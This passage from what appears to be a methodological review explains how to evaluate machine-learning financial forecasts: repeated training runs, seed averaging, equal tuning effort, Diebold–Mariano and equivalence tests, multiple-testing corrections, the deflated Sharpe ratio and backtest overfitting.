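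Results varied less when the work was of higher quality. The non-standard error was 25% smaller for teams with a reproducibility score one standard deviation higher, and 33% smaller for papers with a reviewer rating one standard deviation higher. The teams' experience and publication record made little difference.

Feedback reduced the disagreement further. The teams received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and in the last stage could revise their estimates without providing code. Over these stages, the non-standard error fell by 47%. For market efficiency, a fall of that size would reduce the non-standard error from 6.7 points to about 3.5, close to the sampling error of 3.4 points. Some of this agreement may be imitation, however, since a team could adopt the estimate from a highly rated paper.

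A grid can also understate the disagreement, because it includes only the choices its designers thought of. Chen and colleagues held the test period, the original set of predictors and the construction of the portfolio fixed. They also left out the weight each share receives during training. Alpha Architect, summarizing a 2024 paper by Clint Howard, describes this weighting as an important choice that researchers often overlook.

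When Coqueret tested forecasts of stock-market returns, varying one more design choice widened the average range of $t$-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) by at least 30%. At that rate, varying five more would make the range at least 3.7 times as wide ($1.3^5$). Part of that growth is inevitable, since the highest and lowest of many results lie further apart than those of a few. The interquartile range is less sensitive to the number of designs, but it still depends on which choices the researcher varies.

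Researchers disagree about how much of this variation a paper should report. Lalwani and colleagues cite one proposal to show results for the main alternatives and another to publish the full distribution of results across all designs. They consider the second too computationally demanding for many machine-learning studies, since ten choices with two options each already require 1,024 models. As a compromise, they propose identifying the most influential choices in a smaller experiment and reporting the results for each.

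## Repeated runs, averaging and equal tuning effort

A study can describe all its design choices and still mislead readers if each result comes from a single training run, or if the researchers put more effort into tuning one model than the others.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The best single-layer LSTM in Sitaula and Opitz's benchmark had 30 hidden units and an average RMSE of 54.06 index points, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. The second best had 10 hidden units and averaged 54.48, with a standard deviation of 0.51. If a researcher trained each network only once, the 10-unit network would have the lower RMSE about 29% of the time, assuming RMSEs are normally distributed across runs.

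With $n$ runs of each network, the difference between the two averages has a variance of $(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations between runs. The number of runs needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is therefore

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm when the networks are equally good, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For $\alpha$ = 5% and a power of 80%, the two $z$ values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. The two LSTMs differ by 0.42 points, so

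$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.56^2 + 0.51^2)}{0.42^2} \approx 25.5,$$

or 26 runs of each network. The same formula gives the power for other numbers of runs.

| Runs of each network | Chance of detecting the 0.42-point difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 26 | 81% |
| 30 | 86% |

The figures for three and five runs are somewhat optimistic, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations.

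Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so a gap of 0.21 points would take about 100 runs of each network. Five or six runs would usually be enough to detect the larger gap of 0.90 points between the 30-unit LSTM and persistence.

Researchers have to choose $n$ before they know the standard deviations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot, for example with ten seeds, to estimate how much the difference between two methods varies. The researcher then chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting and calculates the number of seeds from these two figures. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, so if the calculation gives 26 runs, the number actually needed could plausibly be from 12 to 85.

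The guide compares the methods in pairs, seed by seed. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed when a seed creates the same conditions for both methods, such as the same workload in a simulated computer system. It would probably make little difference to the number needed for LSTMs of different sizes, because the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights.

The formula also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) showed in reinforcement learning that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions are violated. When a few runs fail badly, as with the 150-unit simple network in Sitaula and Opitz's benchmark, the median error and the share of failed runs are more informative than the average.

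Simulation can estimate statistical power without assuming normality. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a study outside finance, drew random samples from the results of its five original seeds, multiplied one method's results by 1.5, and counted how often a rank-based test detected the difference. The test detected it 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The study's original five-seed comparison found no significant difference, but with fifteen seeds there was a clear difference from every rival method. However, a simulation based on five results can't include a rare failure that none of those runs produced.

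### More runs or more test periods

Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from training but not the uncertainty from the choice of test days, because every run is tested on the same days. Sitaula and Opitz ran a significance test on an averaged LSTM forecast, and the result implies that the choice of test days gives the gap to persistence a standard error of about 0.55 points. The table combines this with the uncertainty from training.

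| Runs | Standard error from training | From the test period | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Training the network more than about ten times hardly improves the estimate of how it would do in another period. Thirty runs are enough to tell reliably which network was better, but only on these 966 days.

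Testing on more periods helps with both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a researcher tests on $P$ separate periods of equal length and trains $R$ networks for each. If $\tau$ is the standard error from a single test period and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{s^2}{PR}.$$

The total number of training runs is $PR$. If this total is fixed at 30, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the runs among periods, but the first term falls as the number of periods rises. Five runs on each of six periods are therefore better than 30 runs on one. The benefit comes from new test days, so splitting the same 966 days into six blocks would not provide it.

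### Averaging forecasts over seeds

Researchers can also combine the runs into one forecast by averaging their predictions for each day. Let $e_k$ be the error of run $k$ on a test day. Suppose that every run's errors have an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the averaged forecast is the average of the $K$ errors. Its variance contains $K$ individual variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

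$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between runs. The shared part, $\rho\sigma^2$, remains however many networks the researcher trains.

| Networks averaged | Variance left if $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
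| 3 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Three networks remove two-thirds of the variance that averaging can remove, and ten remove 90%.

For price levels, $\rho$ is close to 1 because every run misses the same market moves. Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten 30-unit LSTMs and got an RMSE of 53.90, compared with 54.06 for a typical single run. By the formula, $\rho$ is about 0.993, and averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the RMSE only to about 53.88, which is still worse than persistence at 53.16. The estimate of $\rho$ is rough because the 54.06 comes from a different set of runs, but the conclusion hardly depends on its exact value.

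Averaging can improve trading results much more. Suppose several runs have the same Sharpe ratio and risk, and a trader divides the money equally between them. The average return stays the same, but the standard deviation falls, so the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the runs' returns. For $\rho = 0.5$, three runs raise the ratio by 22% and ten raise it by 35%. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' Sharpe ratios, which combine ten seeds, could therefore be well above what a single network would typically achieve.

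### Three seeds in a futures portfolio

Pollok and Robik (2026), in *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, found this levelling-off in practice. They trained a transformer and an LSTM to maximise the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of 16 US-traded futures contracts, including share indices, currencies, metals and crops. The networks produce portfolio weights directly instead of forecasting prices. The walk-forward test of the full portfolio runs from 2011 to 2024.

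With a single seed, the transformer's Sharpe ratio varied widely and was not reliably different from zero. Averaging three seeds removed much of this variation, and adding more seeds made no meaningful difference. Pollok and Robik don't give the spread between seeds, so readers can't calculate $\rho$ or check how closely the results follow the formula.

The averaged transformer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 before costs, compared with 0.52 for an equal-weight portfolio and 0.50 for the LSTM. Averaging didn't remove the uncertainty from the test period. When Pollok and Robik resampled the returns, the transformer beat the equal-weight portfolio in only 59% of the samples, and they conclude that it matches that portfolio without significantly beating it.

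The paper describes averaging seeds only for the transformer. If the LSTM's result comes from one network, the comparison favours the transformer, and averaging could account for part of its small lead before costs. The lead after costs is harder to explain by averaging. A trading cost of 0.02% reduces the LSTM's Sharpe ratio to 0.33 but the transformer's only to 0.54, because the LSTM trades about eight times as much. Averaging three networks can cancel some random trades, but if those trades were independent, it would reduce them by a factor of only about $\sqrt3$, or 1.7, much less than the eightfold difference.

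Pollok and Robik also tried adding more inputs, tuning separately for each type of asset, and combining the transformer with the LSTM. Averaging over seeds was the only addition that reliably helped.

### A definition of seed stability

How similar do forecasts from different seeds need to be? Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, let the researcher set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$. A method is stable if, for every test case $x$,

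$$P\left(|F_s(x) - F_{s'}(x)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \delta,$$

where $F_s(x)$ and $F_{s'}(x)$ are predictions from two random seeds and the same training data. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, two seeds may differ by 0.1 or more at most 10% of the time. The definition applies to outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

To achieve this stability, Williams and Schuler use a form of bagging. They draw many random subsamples of the training data, train a model on each with its own seed, and average the predictions. If a single model's prediction has variance $v^2$ across subsamples and seeds, the average of $V$ models has variance $v^2/V$. They prove that the average is stable for $k$ test cases when

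$$V \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(4v^2 + \frac{2}{3}\varepsilon\right),$$

using the largest $v^2$ among the test cases. For outcomes between 0 and 1, $v^2$ can't exceed 1/4, so it is always possible to calculate a sufficient number of models.

The paper tests the method only on simulated data, not on financial data. One test used a small neural network trained on 100 simulated observations with 1,000 different seeds. Without bagging, about 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions that differed by more than 0.1. With bagging over 320 subsamples, which is the number the formula gives for one test case if the variance is as large as possible, no pair differed by that much.

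The formula can require far more models than necessary. Suppose an index ranges from 1,000 to 6,000 points, so that a tolerance of 0.01 is 50 points, and individual forecasts vary between subsamples and seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. For 966 test days and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 660 networks. If the differences are normally distributed, two averages of two networks each would agree to within 50 points on every day with more than 99% probability. Williams and Schuler acknowledge that their bound may be prohibitively large. For estimates of treatment effects, they propose adding models gradually until the remaining variation is small enough, and a similar approach could work for forecasts.

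The example also shows that the tolerance has to suit the purpose. Fifty points is far too loose for a threshold rule, so for trading, stability would be better defined by how often two seeds lead to the same position.

When bagging a stock forecaster, drawing random subsamples of the training windows is harmless if all the windows come before the test period. But testing each model on the windows left out of its subsample would cause the same leakage as a random split if the windows overlap. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can make the same poor forecast with every seed.

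### Two hundred LSTMs per fold

Nicolas, Sicard and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?*, trained an unusually large number of networks to forecast weekly Bitcoin returns. In each of four walk-forward folds, they ran 20 separate hyperparameter searches of 75 trials each, then retrained the best configuration from each search with ten different seeds, giving 200 final LSTMs per fold.

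They chose one search by its validation results and averaged the forecasts of its ten retrained networks, rather than all 200. The averaged forecast had an average RMSE of 0.0850, or 8.5 percentage points of weekly return, which is 2.6% below the ARIMA model's 0.0873. The LSTM did better than ARIMA in two of the four folds.

As a robustness check, Nicolas and colleagues also chose the search with the lowest test error in each fold, which lowered the average RMSE to 0.0759, or 13% below ARIMA's. They state that this choice uses the test data and keep it out of the main results. Averaging ten seeds doesn't protect a study from selection among searches. All 20 searches used the same data, search space and number of trials, yet choosing among them by test error made the lead over ARIMA five times as large as in the main results.

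The validation sets may be part of the reason. According to the text, they contain only 36 to 40 weekly returns, although a figure caption gives 24 months. With about 38 weeks, the RMSE of any one configuration has a standard error of around 11%. Much of this error is shared by all configurations, but the rest could easily determine which of 1,500 trials ranks first.

Nicolas and colleagues could have averaged all 200 networks to avoid choosing one search, or shown the range of test errors across the 20 searches alongside the main result. However, they use the LSTM mainly to study which variables influence its forecasts, and they don't claim that it forecasts better than ARIMA.

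### Giving every model the same chance

A comparison of two models is also unfair if the researcher tries 100 configurations of one and leaves the other at its default settings. With an equal tuning budget, each model gets the same number of trials and a comparable range of settings, and the researcher chooses among those settings using only the validation data.

Sitaula and Opitz come close to this standard because they planned the same grid search for every network layout. But the same grid doesn't suit every network equally well. Of the 24 selected configurations, 22 used either the highest or the lowest of the three learning rates, so better rates may lie outside the tested range.

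They also compared the LSTM and the simple network using the layouts with good test results, so the 54.06 is the lowest of 12 test averages. This gives the networks an advantage in the comparison with persistence.

Which model looks better can depend on the number of trials. Suppose the validation RMSE of a randomly chosen configuration is uniformly distributed between 54 and 56 points for Model A and between 53.5 and 60 for Model B. The expected lowest RMSE after $n$ trials is then $54 + 2/(n+1)$ for A and $53.5 + 6.5/(n+1)$ for B.

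| Trials per model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.00 | 56.75 |
| 5 | 54.33 | 54.58 |
| 8 | 54.22 | 54.22 |
| 20 | 54.10 | 53.81 |
| 100 | 54.02 | 53.56 |

Model A would score higher in a study that gave each model five tuning trials, but model B would score higher if each had 20. Reporting accuracy at each number of trials shows readers where the ranking changes.

Researchers can calculate such a curve from a single random search. They list the $N$ trials from lowest to highest validation error. If they had run only $n$ of them, the chance that trial $i$ on the list would have been the best is

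$$\binom{N-i}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting each trial's test error by this probability gives the expected test error for a search of $n$ trials. The calculation doesn't work for searches that use earlier results to pick the next configuration, such as the one by Nicolas and colleagues. Researchers who use such a search need to run it several times independently.

### Is a handful of trials enough?

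In a random search, the chance that at least one of $n$ trials falls among the best 5% of configurations is $1 - 0.95^n$.

| Trials | Chance of a configuration in the best 10% | In the best 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 75 | 99.96% | 98% |

Five trials per search, as in Saidd's benchmark, are enough only if most configurations work about equally well. A model that fails with many settings, as LSTMs sometimes do on price levels, can look much worse than it is. Even 20 trials, the number Kashif and Ślepaczuk used, would miss the best 5% of configurations about a third of the time.

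Trying more configurations also makes it more likely that one will come out best by luck. If each is trained only once, the best result may be due to a good seed, as the tuning experiment by Lin and colleagues showed. A sensible compromise is to train many configurations once, retrain the best few with several new seeds, and choose between them by their average validation error.

### When equal trials mean unequal effort

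Giving two models the same number of tuning trials can take very different amounts of time. Pollok and Robik's LSTM trained about 30 times faster than their transformer, so 20 trials of the transformer would take about as long as 600 of the LSTM. They searched for good training settings on the LSTM and only checked that these worked on the transformer. This saved time but probably favoured the LSTM, and they acknowledge that tuning the transformer separately could change some of their results.

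Researchers can equalise either the number of tuning trials or the computing time for each model, depending on the question. Giving each model the same number of trials suits a study of how accurate each can become with careful tuning, although computationally demanding models may need more computing power than the researcher has. Equal computing time is better for someone who wants the best forecast from a fixed amount of computation. A study can serve both purposes by reporting the number of trials and the time each one took.

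Models also differ in how many settings they have. With five options per setting, a model with two settings has 25 combinations and a model with six has 15,625. Twenty different trials would cover 80% of the first model's combinations but only 0.1% of the second's. Even so, a random trial is equally likely to fall in the best 5% of either model's combinations. The second model is at a disadvantage only if its best 5% still includes combinations much worse than its best one, which is more likely when several settings have to be right at once.

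Informal tuning is harder to equalise. Researchers who develop a new network may spend months adjusting it before the official search begins, and they choose the ranges for that search based on what they learned. The older method typically gets no informal tuning. Counting only the official trials understates how much tuning the new network received, so a paper should at least describe the earlier experiments and report whether those experiments used the test period.

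### One network or an average of ten

Someone could object that averaging changes the thing under test. An average of ten LSTMs takes ten times as long to train, and its accuracy doesn't tell a user what to expect from one LSTM. This is a fair point, because the average error of ten forecasts and the error of their average are different quantities. If $\hat y_k$ is the forecast of run $k$ and $\bar y$ is the average forecast, then on every day

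$$(y - \bar y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(y - \hat y_k)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\hat y_k - \bar y)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the runs disagree. The averaged forecast's mean squared error is therefore never higher than the average mean squared error of the individual runs, and models whose runs disagree more gain more from averaging.

Averaging forecasts from repeated runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A has a typical single-run RMSE of 54.0 and Model B has 54.2, with correlations between the errors of different runs of $\rho = 0.995$ for A and $\rho = 0.98$ for B. Averaging the forecasts from ten runs of each model lowers A's RMSE to 53.88 and B's to 53.71, so Model B becomes the better choice for someone who can train ten networks instead of one.

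Studies should therefore report the average and standard deviation of the individual runs as well as the result of the averaged forecast. They should also average the same number of runs for every model. The averaged forecast also varies with the choice of seeds. A researcher with 30 runs can split them into three groups of ten and see how closely the three averages agree.

A paper that tests a trading strategy also needs to specify what it averaged. Suppose an index stands at 5,000 and three networks forecast 5,001, 5,001 and 4,996 for the next day. The average forecast is 4,999.3, so a rule that compares the average with the current level would bet on a fall. A rule that follows the majority would buy, because two of the three networks forecast a rise.

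## Significance tests, corrections for search and audits

Averaging a network's forecasts over several seeds removes most of the luck in training, but one forecast can still beat another because of which days are in the test set. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, compares the difference in accuracy between two forecasts with how much it would vary by chance with the choice of days.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

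The test starts with the two forecasts' errors on each day $t$. With squared error as the score, the daily difference is

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2,$$

which is positive when the first forecast did worse. The researcher averages these differences over the $T$ test days and divides by the standard error of that average:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat s^2/T}}.$$

For one-day forecasts, $\hat s^2$ is the variance of the daily differences. Forecasts $h$ days ahead have overlapping errors when $h > 1$, so $\hat s^2$ also includes the covariances between differences on nearby days. A small-sample correction multiplies the test statistic by $\sqrt{(T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T)/T}$. The researcher then compares the corrected statistic with a $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom.

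Here is a test with only four days.

| Day | Network's error | Persistence error | Difference in squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −25 | 275 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | −475 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 | −60 | −55 | 575 |

The average difference is 112.5 with a standard error of 191.5, so the statistic is 0.59, or 0.51 after the correction. With four days, the statistic would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level.

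Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to the average forecast of ten 30-unit LSTMs, which had an RMSE of 53.90 index points, against 53.16 for persistence. Its squared error was higher by an average of 79.5 squared points over the 966 test days. The statistic was +1.35 and the $p$-value was 0.178, meaning that if the two forecasts were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The averaged three-layer simple network had an RMSE of 53.71, a statistic of +1.15 and a $p$-value of 0.250.

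The LSTM's standard error is $79.5/1.35$, or about 59 squared points. To beat persistence significantly at the 5% level, a forecast with the same standard error would need a mean squared error at least $1.96 \times 59 \approx 115$ squared points lower. That would reduce the RMSE by 1.1 index points, from 53.16 to about 52.06.

A forecast that stayed closer to today's price would have a smaller standard error, but it could still be hard to tell apart from persistence. Suppose a network predicts the right direction on 55% of days and always places its forecast the best fixed distance from today's price, about 4.2 points. By Zhang's formula, it lowers the mean squared error by 18 squared points. If daily moves are normally distributed, the standard error is about 14.5, so the test would detect this skill only about one time in four. A study of direction should instead test the share of correct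 signs, which would detect the skill about 87% of the time, assuming the market rises and falls equally often.

### Why a non-significant result does not mean equality

The 95% confidence interval for the LSTM's extra squared error runs from about −36 to +195 squared points. In RMSE, the LSTM could be anywhere from 0.3 points better than persistence to 1.8 points worse. Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge that their test set is too small to show a meaningful difference, and that the result doesn't prove the forecasts equally accurate.

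An equivalence test can support a claim of equality. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences above the margin and below minus the margin. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. For the LSTM, that interval runs from −17 to +176 squared points, so the data support equality only if a difference of about 1.6 index points is too small to matter.

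*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* reported a much tighter bound for its trained and frozen quantum circuits. An equivalence test put their annual Sharpe ratios within 0.03 of each other ($p = 0.0055$). But the comparison between the trained circuit and a network with no circuit could only rule out differences larger than 0.50, so whether those two perform equally remains almost open.

### Holm's procedure for many comparisons

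A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. Sitaula and Opitz's benchmark has 24 networks and five regressions. If the 29 tests were independent, testing each model against persistence would give at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{29}$, or 77%. The actual probability would be lower because the forecasts are so similar.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The first $p$-value above its threshold and all later ones count as not significant.

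| $p$-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, the third result would also be significant. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.0125 for all four results, only the first would be significant.

Nine architectures form 36 pairs, so under Holm's procedure the smallest $p$-value has to be below about 0.0014 to be significant at the 5% level. The procedure is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it can be too strict when they are closely related. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for these relationships by resampling the data.

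*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) distinguishes the family-wise error rate, the chance of one or more false positives, from the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are false. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate. Someone screening hundreds of signals for further study may accept a few false positives and prefer to control the false discovery rate.

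Harvey (2013) expresses a correction for multiple tests as a "haircut" on the reported Sharpe ratio. For example, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years has a $t$-statistic of 3.16 and a $p$-value of about 0.0016. If it was the best of 20 strategies, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the $p$-value by 20, to 0.031. That corresponds to a $t$-statistic of 2.15 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.68, a haircut of 32%.

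### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction designed for trading strategies. It accounts for the number of strategies the researcher tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate how high the best Sharpe ratio would be, on average, among $N$ independent strategies with no skill:

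$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $c$ is Euler's constant (about 0.577) and $e$ is about 2.718. The second step compares the selected strategy's ratio with this hurdle:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3 SR + \frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

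The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is high when extreme days are frequent. If the Sharpe ratio is positive, negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the denominator larger. For daily data, $SR$ and $SR_0$ must be daily ratios.

The result is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio equals the hurdle would score below the observed ratio. Researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The next table assumes 1,000 days of normally distributed returns, an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the trials' annual ratios.

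| Trials | Hurdle (annual) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 1.53 | 0.48 |

A return history that would be strong evidence of skill if it came from the only trial run is no evidence of skill if it was the best of 500 trials.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tests 901 trading rules for the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. The best rule has a deflated ratio of 0.423. A value below 0.5 means that it performed worse than the best of 901 unskilled rules would be expected to.

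Short tests make the hurdle much higher. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials and has 139 test days, which puts the hurdle at 0.26 per day, or just over 4 in annual terms. All of its strategies fall well short. The paper uses a count of 1,620 trials for later strategies, but by the formula, tripling the count raises the hurdle only to about 0.29. A rough count is therefore often good enough if it has the right order of magnitude.

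The formula doesn't estimate the winner's true Sharpe ratio. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) addresses that problem and notes that the strategy with the highest observed ratio may not have the highest true one. If all the strategies were equally good, the average of their observed ratios would be a better estimate of the winner's true ratio than its own observed ratio.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

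*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) evaluates the process of selecting a strategy rather than the selected strategy itself. A backtest simulates a strategy on past data. The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the strategy with the best result on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest.

To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, the researcher puts the returns of all $N$ strategies in a table, one column each, and divides the history into an even number of blocks. The researcher then chooses half the blocks, finds the strategy that did best on them, and records its rank on the other half. This is repeated for every way of choosing half the blocks. The estimate is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half. The software library fynance uses 16 blocks by default, which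 gives 12,870 cases.

The example below has four strategies and four blocks, with returns in per cent. Strategy D holds cash.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum of returns as the score, there are six ways to choose two blocks.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's return on the other blocks | Rank there |
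|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | −3 | 4th |
| 1, 3 | A | 2 | 2nd |
| 1, 4 | A | 1 | 3rd |
| 2, 3 | C | −2 | 4th |
| 2, 4 | B | 2 | 2nd |
| 3, 4 | C | −3 | 4th |

The winner ranks in the lower half in four of six cases, so the estimate is 67%. B earns steady returns but wins only once, because the procedure tends to choose strategies with a few very good blocks.

Strategies with no skill give an estimate of around 50%. A low estimate means that rankings persist, but the top-ranked strategy may still lose money. Leakage can also produce a low estimate by making the same strategy win in every block.

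Bailey and colleagues proposed the method because they consider a single test set unreliable for trading strategies. A researcher who knows how markets behaved in the test period may design a strategy to suit it, even unintentionally. They also cite advice against setting aside a test set when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, or almost 20 years of weekly data.

### The missing number of trials

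Each of these corrections depends on a record of the search.

| Method | What the researcher must record | If failed trials are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Holm's procedure | The $p$-value of every comparison | The thresholds are too lenient |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of independent trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios | The hurdle is usually too low |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | The return history of every trial | The estimate covers only the choice among the remaining trials |

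Bailey and colleagues write that published backtests almost never report how many trials were run. A separate paper by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues cites a limit of 45 strategy variations for five years of daily data. The hurdle formula gives a reason for this limit. An unskilled strategy's annual Sharpe ratio, measured over five years, has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the best of 45 such strategies would have a ratio of about 1.0 on average.

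Even a complete list leaves the number of *independent* trials uncertain, since two LSTMs that differ only in dropout may make nearly the same trades. One solution is to group similar strategies and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups this way. Over 179 months, the observed monthly ratio was 0.09 and the hurdle was 0.11, which gave a deflated ratio of 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials as independent, with the same variance, would have raised the hurdle to about 0.25 and lowered the deflated ratio to about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a better one could pass or fail depending on how the researcher groups the trials.

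Software can count the trials. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model develops trading strategies and a ledger records every distinct strategy evaluation. The deflated ratio then uses the recorded number of trials instead of the researcher's estimate. The ledger can't include ideas that someone tried before using the system, or strategies that other people tested on the same price history.

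### When the portfolio comes from a fitted network

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio normally treats the portfolio's trades as given. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) consider trades chosen by a model trained on limited data. They want to know the Sharpe ratio of a trading rule that used the true expected returns given the available inputs. The model only approximates those expected returns, and the ordinary confidence interval ignores the approximation error.

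In one of their examples, the ratio of bias to standard error is proportional to $\sqrt{T}\,a_T$ for the ordinary estimate and $\sqrt{T}\,a_T^2$ for the corrected one, where $T$ is the number of periods and $a_T$ is the size of the pattern that the model misses. If $a_T = T^{-1/3}$ and constants are ignored, 1,000 periods give ratios of 3.2 for the ordinary estimate and 0.32 for the corrected one. A million periods give 10 and 0.1. More data therefore makes the ordinary interval worse, because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks.

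The correction combines the network's forecast errors with a measure of how strongly the portfolio weights respond to the forecasts. It removes the largest part of the bias without retraining the network.

Barendse and Cheng tested this with simulated returns and a small neural network. A correct 5% test should reject a true value 5% of the time. When the portfolio timed the whole market, the ordinary test rejected the true value 6.9% of the time with 50 assets and 54.4% with 500. The corrected test rejected it 5.3% of the time with 50 assets and 7.4% with 500. Adding assets reduced the random noise in the index but not the network's error about an input that all the assets shared.

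They then used nine forecasting methods, including five neural networks, on US shares from 1987 to 2021. When the methods timed the S&P 500, all nine Sharpe ratios were significantly above zero under the ordinary test, but only six were under the corrected test. The three that lost significance all came from neural networks. For the two-layer network, the ratio barely changed, from 0.492 to 0.487, but its standard error rose from 0.196 to 0.273. No timing strategy significantly beat holding the market under either test.

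Portfolios that bought the shares with the highest forecasts and shorted those with the lowest did much better. Five methods, including the networks with one and two hidden layers, significantly beat all three market benchmarks under both tests. The correction lowered the one-layer network's Sharpe ratio only from 2.20 to 2.17.

The method doesn't correct for the number of models tried, but these five results remain significant under Holm's procedure. There are 54 comparisons with benchmarks, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/54, or 0.00093. The smallest corrected $t$-statistic among the five methods is 3.32, which gives a $p$-value of about 0.0009. However, the Sharpe ratios don't include trading costs, and none of the networks is an LSTM.

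An investor who plans to use a particular fitted network may care more about that network's Sharpe ratio than about the ratio that perfect forecasts would give. The ordinary test suits that investor better. The corrected test is more useful for judging whether a set of inputs contains valuable information.

### Evaluation contracts and executable checks

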